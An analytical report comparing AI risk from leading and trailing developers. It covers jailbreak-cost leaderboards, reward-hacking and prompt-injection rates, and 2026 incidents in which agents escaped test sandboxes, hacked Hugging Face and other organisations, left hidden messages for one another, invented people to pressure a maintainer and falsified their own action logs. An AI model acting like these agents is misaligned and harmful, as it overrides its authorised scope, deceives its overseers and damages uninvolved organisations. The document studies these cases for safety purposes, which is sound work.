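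None of the lags in the table concerns biology, where a short lag would be most worrying. AISI says that its results on hacking do not carry over to other abilities. A model's general ability is probably some guide to how well it can explain laboratory work, but a model trained without dangerous biology data could do well on general tests and still be of little use for making a weapon. Without direct measurements, it is unclear whether the lag in biology is shorter or longer than the one in hacking.

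For loss of control, the lag between leaders and followers has to be measured from when a system first exists, because control can be lost before any release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before it was announced, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly had much stronger unreleased models in November. By this measure, the leaders are further ahead than the published figures imply, unless the followers hold their own models back for as long.

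Scott Alexander argues that aligned systems at the leading companies would have about six months to prepare for a dangerous open model. His estimate is near the top of the published range, though the hidden models make it more plausible. But all these lags date from a period when people still did much of the research. If AI begins to improve AI quickly, a four-month lag could leave followers much further behind in ability than it does today.

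## Whether followers' models are less well safeguarded

AISI estimated that open-weight models match closed models at hacking four to seven months later. A model that follows in this way adds less danger if its safeguards are just as good. Several organisations tested safeguards in 2026, and the open models usually did worse. But closed models from xAI and Google also did badly, and on one test they did worse than the open ones.

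### What GLM-5.2 refused

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (work that could be used for medicine or weapons). Claude Opus 4.7, only a few months ahead in ability on these subjects, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web.

The US government's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) separated openly malicious requests from technical work that could help attackers or defenders. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a harmful purpose, and still refused most of them when the testers used a publicly known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. It never refused when asked to write working exploits for ten tasks from ExploitBench. SaferAI's tasks were probably more like these ten, which would explain why SaferAI recorded no refusals.

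In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so some of the answers may have been wrong.

CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with only the model's trained refusals, as someone who had downloaded it would. This is a fair comparison of what attackers face, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from weaker training and how much from the missing filters. Because a determined user could also remove GLM-5.2's trained refusals, CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

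### Closed models that broke for under $300

Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a July test of four closed models under identical conditions. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from widely available techniques and another 500 with expert guidance. They tried these on harmful requests in five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking). They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

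| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Experts broke Grok 4.5 in 77% of their attempts. For hacking alone, the cost of breaking it fell to $24, though *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that the dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with Far.ai's tools, and are not market prices. The results of zero for Claude and GPT don't prove that these models are secure, since Far.ai left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful.

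Far.ai argues that an attacker who meets a refusal will try other models, so the field's security depends heavily on its weakest capable models. Two of those in July were closed, and one came from Google, which counts as a leader. Developers can patch closed models, which also have an advantage not shown in the table. An attacker who goes from one company's service to the next may attract attention, while someone who runs GLM-5.2 on rented chips attracts much less.

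### Cheating and hijacking

Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1 to compare open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Two of them test how models behave as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. One covers reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task. The other covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the model reads while working.

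Press accounts by iAfrica and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give the following rates. Lower is better on both tests.

| Test | Model | Weights | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | 0.8% |
| Reward hacking | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | closed | 4.1% |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.7 | closed | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | 62.8% |
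| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon | closed | 2.3% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Carbon | closed | 2.5% |
| Prompt injection | Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 64.7% |
| Prompt injection | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | open | 94.3% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates of reward hacking. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* notes that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated even more often. Gray Swan used only 25 scenarios, so the difference between 0.8% and 4.1% may not mean much, but the difference between 4% and 50% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

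Open models were generally more vulnerable to prompt injection. Each rate in the table is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, which makes the weaker models look worse than the single-attack rates would. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, Nvidia's 94.3% would mean about 17% per attack, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64.7% about 7%, and Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% less than 0.2%. The attacks are surely not independent, but the gap is very large on any reasonable assumption.

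Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, which could have created a conflict of interest. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, and Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection.

### Openness, lateness and carelessness

A follower's model may have weak safeguards because its weights are open, because its developer is behind, or because its developer took too little care. The headline comparisons, usually between a Chinese open model and an American closed one, do not separate these causes. Each cause requires a different policy, since a ban on publishing weights would not affect a careless developer whose model is closed.

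Openness cannot explain Far.ai's results, because all four models were closed. Nor can it explain the open models' poor scores on reward hacking, because models learn to reward hack in training, and publishing their weights afterwards doesn't make them do it more. Those scores must come from how the developers trained the models. Openness may account for part of the gap in prompt injection, because the developer of a closed model can put filters around it. But careful training also helps. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 withstood all 31 publicly available hijacking attacks and resisted automated attacks for longer than the other open models, though not for as long as the American closed ones.

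How far a developer trails the frontier explains little about how well its models are safeguarded. Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the frontier laboratories, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a model's capability correlates only weakly with its resistance to jailbreaks. Differences in capability account for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and he attributes improvements to investment. Far.ai also tested the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks in those either. Results were more mixed when xAI moved from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5. The ten universal jailbreaks that experts had found for biology disappeared, but the newer model was at least as easy to break in the other four domains.

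A follower should even have an advantage, because it can copy safeguards that others have already worked out. Far.ai says that developers already use defences against every weakness it found, and have described them publicly. But the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, so a company that rushes its models out may not have had time to build them. The lack of time would be due partly to being behind, but mostly to the company's choice of when to release.

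Carelessness is therefore the best explanation for the weak closed models, and for some of the weakness of the open ones. "Carelessness" is a little harsh for developers with small budgets. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, although the stock market valued the company at about $65 billion by July 2026. Google and xAI can't blame a lack of money. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026) points to a similar difference between closed developers when models are asked to argue people into crime or extremism. GPT and Claude models had improved since an earlier test, while Gemini had got worse.

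A published safety policy is weak evidence that a developer takes care. A November 2025 table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Z.ai still published none for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. But xAI and Google had frameworks, and breaking their models' safeguards cost less than $300. Some Chinese developers may also be putting their effort elsewhere. Stanford researcher Graham Webster told reporters that China's rules concentrate more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

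Open developers can be careful too. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the developers of this Swiss open-weight model tested it for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, including versions whose refusals they had removed. This is the right test for an open release because it measures what a hostile user could get. They also had two outside security organisations test its hacking ability. Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3 than with GLM-5.2, since selected security partners tested the model during the two-week delay. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) notes that this measure was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have a lasting requirement that organisations register before using their strongest hacking models. Even a careful developer cannot impose a registration rule on weights that anyone can download.

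### Which safeguards survive publication

A developer that publishes a model can no longer monitor or recall it, and Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer also cannot update the model's filters. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Published model on someone else's computer |
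|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer runs and updates them | Work only if the user installs them |
| Monitoring and bans | Available | Gone |
| Repair or withdrawal | Possible at any time | Possible only for later versions |
| Trained refusals | Present | Present until someone removes them |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Stays out | Stays out unless someone puts it back |

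Separate filters still help honest users. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open model that screens text and images against written rules. A hospital that runs its own chatbot might well install it, but a criminal would not. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, says companies that host open models themselves want to know that a model has "reasonable alignment built in". Trained refusals and resistance to hijacking matter a great deal to these companies. But Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

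Safeguards last much longer when developers leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as Casper reported. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch without text relevant to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on such text and did no worse on unrelated tests. But they were small, with 6.9 billion parameters compared with 320 billion for GLM-5.3. A filtered model can also use dangerous documents that someone gives it, so filtering hinders novices more than people who already have the material.

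Modular training aims at the same result by concentrating dangerous knowledge in one part of a model, which the developer deletes before publishing the rest. In principle, one training run could then produce a full version for vetted users and a reduced one for everybody. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small scale in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) by removing knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as restoring knowledge suppressed in a finished model by a common method. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei called recent work on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio potentially promising for open models, though he wanted testing to settle the matter.

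Both methods suit biology better than hacking. A model can write good software without containing information on how to grow a virus, but finding flaws in code is close to ordinary programming, so a developer that removes one skill will probably damage the other. Moonshot says it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Independent tests of how much hacking skill the model still has, and how quickly the rest returns, would help show how well this works at full scale.

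When deciding how much danger is acceptable, open developers often compare a new model with what people can already download. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released gpt-oss in 2025. According to Zhang, the company found that the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of its best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. It concluded that the release could add some new biological capability, and went ahead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes the same approach to a newer open model, and gives the wide availability of comparable models as one reason for judging the model's chemical risk acceptable.

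The reasoning is sound for a single release, since an attacker gains little from a second model with the same abilities. Over many releases, however, one careless developer lowers the standard for all the others. If someone publishes a model that can help make a weapon, the next developer can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing to what an attacker can already do.

### What a refusal test leaves out

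Refusal tests measure how a model responds to a person who wants to do harm, so they don't directly measure the risk of loss of control, which depends on what the model does when nobody has asked for harm.

In an experiment that Anthropic reported in November 2025, researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on such tasks, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive people about its goals, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming, so it could have scored well on a refusal test conducted as a conversation.

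Reward hacking bears more directly on control, because the model is pursuing something other than what its user wants. Even so, a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has dangerous aims. Anthropic's researchers found that a model told during training that cheating was allowed still cheated but developed far less deception and sabotage. A low rate is not conclusive either. Rogero (2026) argues in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a MIRI report, that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, and testers may miss some of those. Grok 4.7's rate of 50.9% is a bad sign about how xAI trains its models, but it doesn't measure the chance that xAI would lose control of a superintelligence.

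Some researchers test for control more directly. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) measures whether a model can find its own weights and copy them to other computers, and how far it evades monitoring, on a scale from noticing oversight to dismantling it. Beam's developers audited their model for misaligned actions it might attempt if given the opportunity, and rated the risk of losing control as "Limited". They reserve the "Critical" rating for a model that its operators could no longer reliably observe, steer or stop. Such an audit is more informative than a refusal test, but the developers judged their own product, and a low rating that results from weak capabilities is poor evidence about the model's successors.

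These tests are therefore only weak evidence about p and q, the chances that a leader or a follower loses control. The Gray Swan results give some reason to think that xAI and Moonshot would be less careful builders than OpenAI or Anthropic. But Google, a leader, did worst on reward hacking in the same results. OpenAI's models had the lowest rate in December, but in July OpenAI models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

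## Where the dangerous incidents of 2025 and 2026 began

In July 2026, a model that only OpenAI had access to led an attack on Hugging Face, though nobody at the company had told it to attack anyone. This is the clearest case so far of a leading laboratory's system going beyond its limits. Other leading laboratories then found similar cases, and a few were found among the laboratories that follow them. But most of the public information comes from the companies responsible, and some companies look for such incidents much harder than others.

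### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have no solution. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found ways to leave one another messages in shared software and to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. By July 19 they also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

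Three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. They estimate in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the task answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

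Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. OpenAI attributes part of this behaviour to training, because one of the runs that contributed to the main model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating.

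OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. Its agents first got onto the internet on May 26, and at about that time an internal team noticed the unapproved access and the messages. The people who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant what that team had noticed was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on July 19, which was 54 days after they first got out and three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

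The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell counts this among the "significant loss of control events" already happening (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*). He is right by the standard of a United Nations scientific panel, which uses "loss of control" for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. MIRI uses it for something worse, a system that nobody can stop afterwards. OpenAI did stop these agents once it understood what they were doing, and locked away the main model's weights.

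### What others found when they looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the security firm Irregular had left the connection open.

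In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. That is reasonable for much of what happened, but Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and it never stopped for that reason. The newest of the three models did stop, but only after breaking in. Anthropic sees this as a hint that more advanced models behave better, though three uncontrolled cases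 are very little evidence.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident on July 28. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off Anthropic's filters, so the agent had not escaped from anything. No laboratory was running the model, so poor supervision inside the leading companies cannot fully explain such incidents.

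More cases emerged in the autumn, most of them involving OpenAI. *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), from the small outlet YAC News, reports that Australia opened a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server. In mid-November California sued OpenAI. The state's prosecutors cite at least 80 incidents, involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government sites among others, and say that most of the break-ins OpenAI reported to the affected organisations had never become public (Inc. Russia). Some allegedly exposed employees' personal data. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says that every large developer faces such risks. No court has tested the allegations yet.

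Some problems stayed inside the company. On November 18 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had not run them. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company's own testing is supposed to catch such problems, though Astra's engineers had presumably been using the model for some time before the decision to shelve its release.

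Google's best-documented case began with an outside customer. In October the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to find nonexistent official answers to mathematics problems, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents then probed the website of Epoch AI, which owns the benchmark containing the problems, for passwords and confidential records, and some posed as its staff (AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*). When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. The instructions were extreme, but customers who want results may well write similar ones.

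### Incidents with followers' models

The best-known case from a Chinese developer is Kimi K3's escape from a test in the summer. Frontier Security, an American research company, was testing the model in a sandbox (an isolated environment) from AISI when the model escaped (The Star's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026)). OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that it reached the internet by exploiting a configuration flaw. It did not try to break into anyone else's systems, and no direct harm followed. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, was more worried about what people could do with the model, since it is public and lacks the guardrails that might stop them.

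Two American followers have also had incidents. The Star lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that reported escapes from testing that summer, and says the American models in those cases also hacked outside institutions. In November, Meta's employees complained that its Muse agent had been reading private messages without their permission. Meta told Reuters that these were isolated incidents (Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*). The same article reports that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 unsuccessful attempts in five days to get into the work applications of employees at NewCore, after one owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. NewCore sells security for AI agents, so it profits from such findings.

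The known cases therefore cluster among American companies at least as clearly as among the leading laboratories. This matters for explaining the cases, because Meta was roughly as far behind the frontier as Moonshot.

### When people gave the orders

In all the cases described so far, AI agents caused or attempted harm that nobody had ordered. The best-documented case of deliberate misuse by people also involved a leading laboratory. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers had deceived the model by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

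This shows that a closed model's safeguards can fail against a capable state. But Anthropic was able to notice the campaign, ban the accounts and warn the victims because the attackers were using its servers. The developer of an open-weight model could have done none of this. Investigators of an ordinary break-in often cannot tell which model, if any, the intruders used. They could tell in the case of the European telecom provider, whose attackers used a jailbroken DeepSeek agent. Attackers are not publicly known to have caused a catastrophe with an open-weight model, but a good deal of lesser harm could go unattributed.

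In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a follower's open model, to help analyse the intrusion, which a leader's unreleased model had carried out (The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)). This counts in the followers' favour and reverses the usual story, though for only one victim.

### Why the known cases cluster at a few American companies

More capable agents may cause more incidents because they are better at getting past obstacles and can work longer on hard tasks. AISI's incident allows an unusually direct comparison of models, since the institute ran seven in the same evaluation and reviewed every run.

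| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five. The figures for the other models are much less conclusive. The five unnamed models had no incidents in 44 runs, but that would happen more than a quarter of the time even if they had the same tendency as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison therefore singles out only Mythos 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol, another leader's model, looks more like the rest. Even the figure for Mythos 5 may be inflated, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI's summary does not name the five other models, so it is unclear whether any of them came from followers.

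Capability is also a poor explanation for the Anthropic cases, because Claude got in through weak passwords and other basic failings. The US standards agency NIST (2026) concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A follower's model could probably have done much of what Claude did if its testers had left the same connection open.

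Another explanation is that the leaders test more and disclose more. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, and found them only because it went back to look. At that rate, a developer that ran 10,000 such tests would have about an 80% chance of no incident, even if its models and precautions were no better than Anthropic's. A developer that never reviewed its records would have nothing to report even if incidents had occurred. Moonshot's one known case became public through an outside company, and Moonshot did not immediately comment.

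Even the leading laboratories have disclosed only part of what happened. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, though presumably many were trivial. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and it wants the companies to log incidents systematically and let independent investigators examine the worst (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

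Independent investigation has limits too. OpenAI chose the dates that the METR team could examine, which left out the earlier incidents during training and the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. It could also remove non-public information from the published account, although the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they admit they were aware that they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. In a pilot programme that OpenAI announced in November, Apollo Research can study only models and training periods that the two have agreed in advance.

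The number of known incidents therefore depends on how often a company's systems misbehave, how hard the company looks for problems and how many it admits. Outsiders can rarely separate these three factors. The company that looks hardest and admits most will have the worst record, which gives the others a reason not to look. Governments also examine the leading laboratories and their followers unequally. The White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risk cover certain closed models but not open ones, according to The Next Web.

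In September, Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, offered a third explanation: American developers, with their massive computing power, may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive. He said Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they feel the risks too, while balancing development against safety (The Standard, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*). Huawei is China's main supplier of the hardware for training advanced models, so it would benefit commercially from faster development. An Oxford researcher nevertheless agreed with his premise (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*).

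It is plausible that the Hugging Face attack began with a leading laboratory because it required skills that few models had in July. Capability explains less about Meta, a follower that reported its own incident. The explanation can be tested soon, as followers' models catch up. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, Chinese developers should match July's public American models between about November 2026 and February 2027, and most of that period is still ahead. The model that led the attack was unreleased, so matching it could take longer. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

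The columnist Catherine Thorbecke accepts that worrying behaviour from Chinese agents is probably only a matter of time, but rejects acceleration as the answer (Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). She notes that Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents, and that a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Chinese officials had recognised the danger well before July, writing in a September 2024 safety framework that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

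If Xu is right, the incidents cluster among the leaders' models because followers have yet to reach the same stage, and the clustering gives no reason to think followers will handle that stage better. They would reach it with models whose safeguards have mostly tested worse, and with less outside scrutiny. Someone could therefore accept that nearly all known incidents began with the leaders' models and still expect most future ones to begin elsewhere.

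The evidence more strongly supports a narrower conclusion. The leaders' systems have attacked outsiders without orders on several occasions and at more than one company, and their developers often learned of it weeks or months later. This weakens the case for trusting the leaders to be careful. It does little to show whether followers are more careful, because nobody has searched their test runs on a comparable scale (141,006 runs).

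### Small failures and catastrophic ones

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get a better score on a test, and the attack on Hugging Face wound down when many of their runs ended. Mythos 5 failed to get its code past one alert volunteer. The incidents are evidence about the chance that a system gets past its limits. The chance that a leader loses control with catastrophic results (p in the earlier formula) is that chance multiplied by the chance that nobody can then stop the system.

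The record so far is mildly reassuring about current systems. If companies have had tens of thousands of incidents and none ended in disaster, then a single escape by a present-day model very seldom leads to one. But people could still switch those systems off, so it would be a mistake to draw the same conclusion about a superintelligence.

OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators added, in the Planned Obsolescence blog post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that it "might be the last one we get". The investigation gives some support to that fear. Agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, wrongly believing that the scorer would read them, and had succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated. The falsifications were small and the investigators found them, but a more capable system might falsify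 its records without being detected.

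## What followers would do if the leaders stopped

The risk formula treated the leader and the followers as separate sources of danger. It assumed that if the leader refused to build a superintelligence, the same five followers would still arrive and be just as careless. That assumption simplified the arithmetic, but it is probably wrong because followers react to what leaders do.

People who blame the leaders think they create much of the followers' danger. A leader shows that something is possible, which makes rivals more willing to fund it. Its public models also produce text that rivals can train on, and its progress makes them hurry. If so, a leader that stopped would slow everyone behind it. People who worry more about the followers reply that the others would carry on and someone less careful would take the lead. Both claims can be partly true, since a follower could reach the same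 capabilities a year later. The dispute is then about how much slower and how much more careless the followers would be.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

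A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At µ = 1, a team that drops every precaution can just make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

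Suppose that two teams each know how capable the other is, and that the stronger team is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The weaker team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected gain of roughly s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e), because the stronger team avoids disaster with probability s. The weaker team therefore does better by overtaking if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), that is, if s is greater than Δ/e. To prevent this, the stronger team can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), it takes 30% of full precautions and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 1 − µ/(3e) as long as µ is below e.

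If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. A team that cuts safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The cut also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(2e), which gives a risk of 1 − µ/(2e), or zero once µ reaches 2e. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses s = x/(e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

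The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Less enmity lowers the risk throughout. More teams usually raise it, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams gamble, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. (At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.)

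Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities are always the safest, because a team has more reason to take risks once it learns that it is weak or that a rival is close. Teams can get this information from public rankings of AI models. But Armstrong and colleagues note that keeping results secret makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

The model assumes that the first AI decides everything, that every team has the same enmity and the same attitude to safety, and that precautions always slow a team down. Teams cut corners only to win, so a team with no rival would take every precaution. If the leader in a two-team race withdrew, the follower would therefore become perfectly safe. This supports the view that leaders create the followers' danger, but only because the model leaves out the followers that the opposing view is about, those who are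 careless by habit or short of money.

With three teams, a withdrawal can raise the risk even in the model. Suppose the capabilities are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.55, everyone knows them, and e = 1. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so the risk is 60%. If it withdraws, the next team leads by only 0.05 and the risk rises to 95%. If the capabilities are instead 1.0, 0.95 and 0.3, the leader's withdrawal cuts the risk from 95% to 35%. The effect of a withdrawal therefore depends on how close the remaining teams are to each other.

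In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google overtake one another within weeks, so none of them has much of a lead to use for safety work. If one withdrew, the other two would still be close competitors. If all three withdrew, the race would continue among a group that includes Meta, xAI, Amazon and Moonshot, which are also close to one another.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Several companies have written a similar pressure into their safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of the thirteen organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) allowed for comparison with competitors' models.

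Several AI developers' safety policies have clauses that rely on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. OpenAI's is the most detailed. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may loosen its own, but it must first confirm the facts and judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind may relax the security around a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta counts a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not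 occur without that model.

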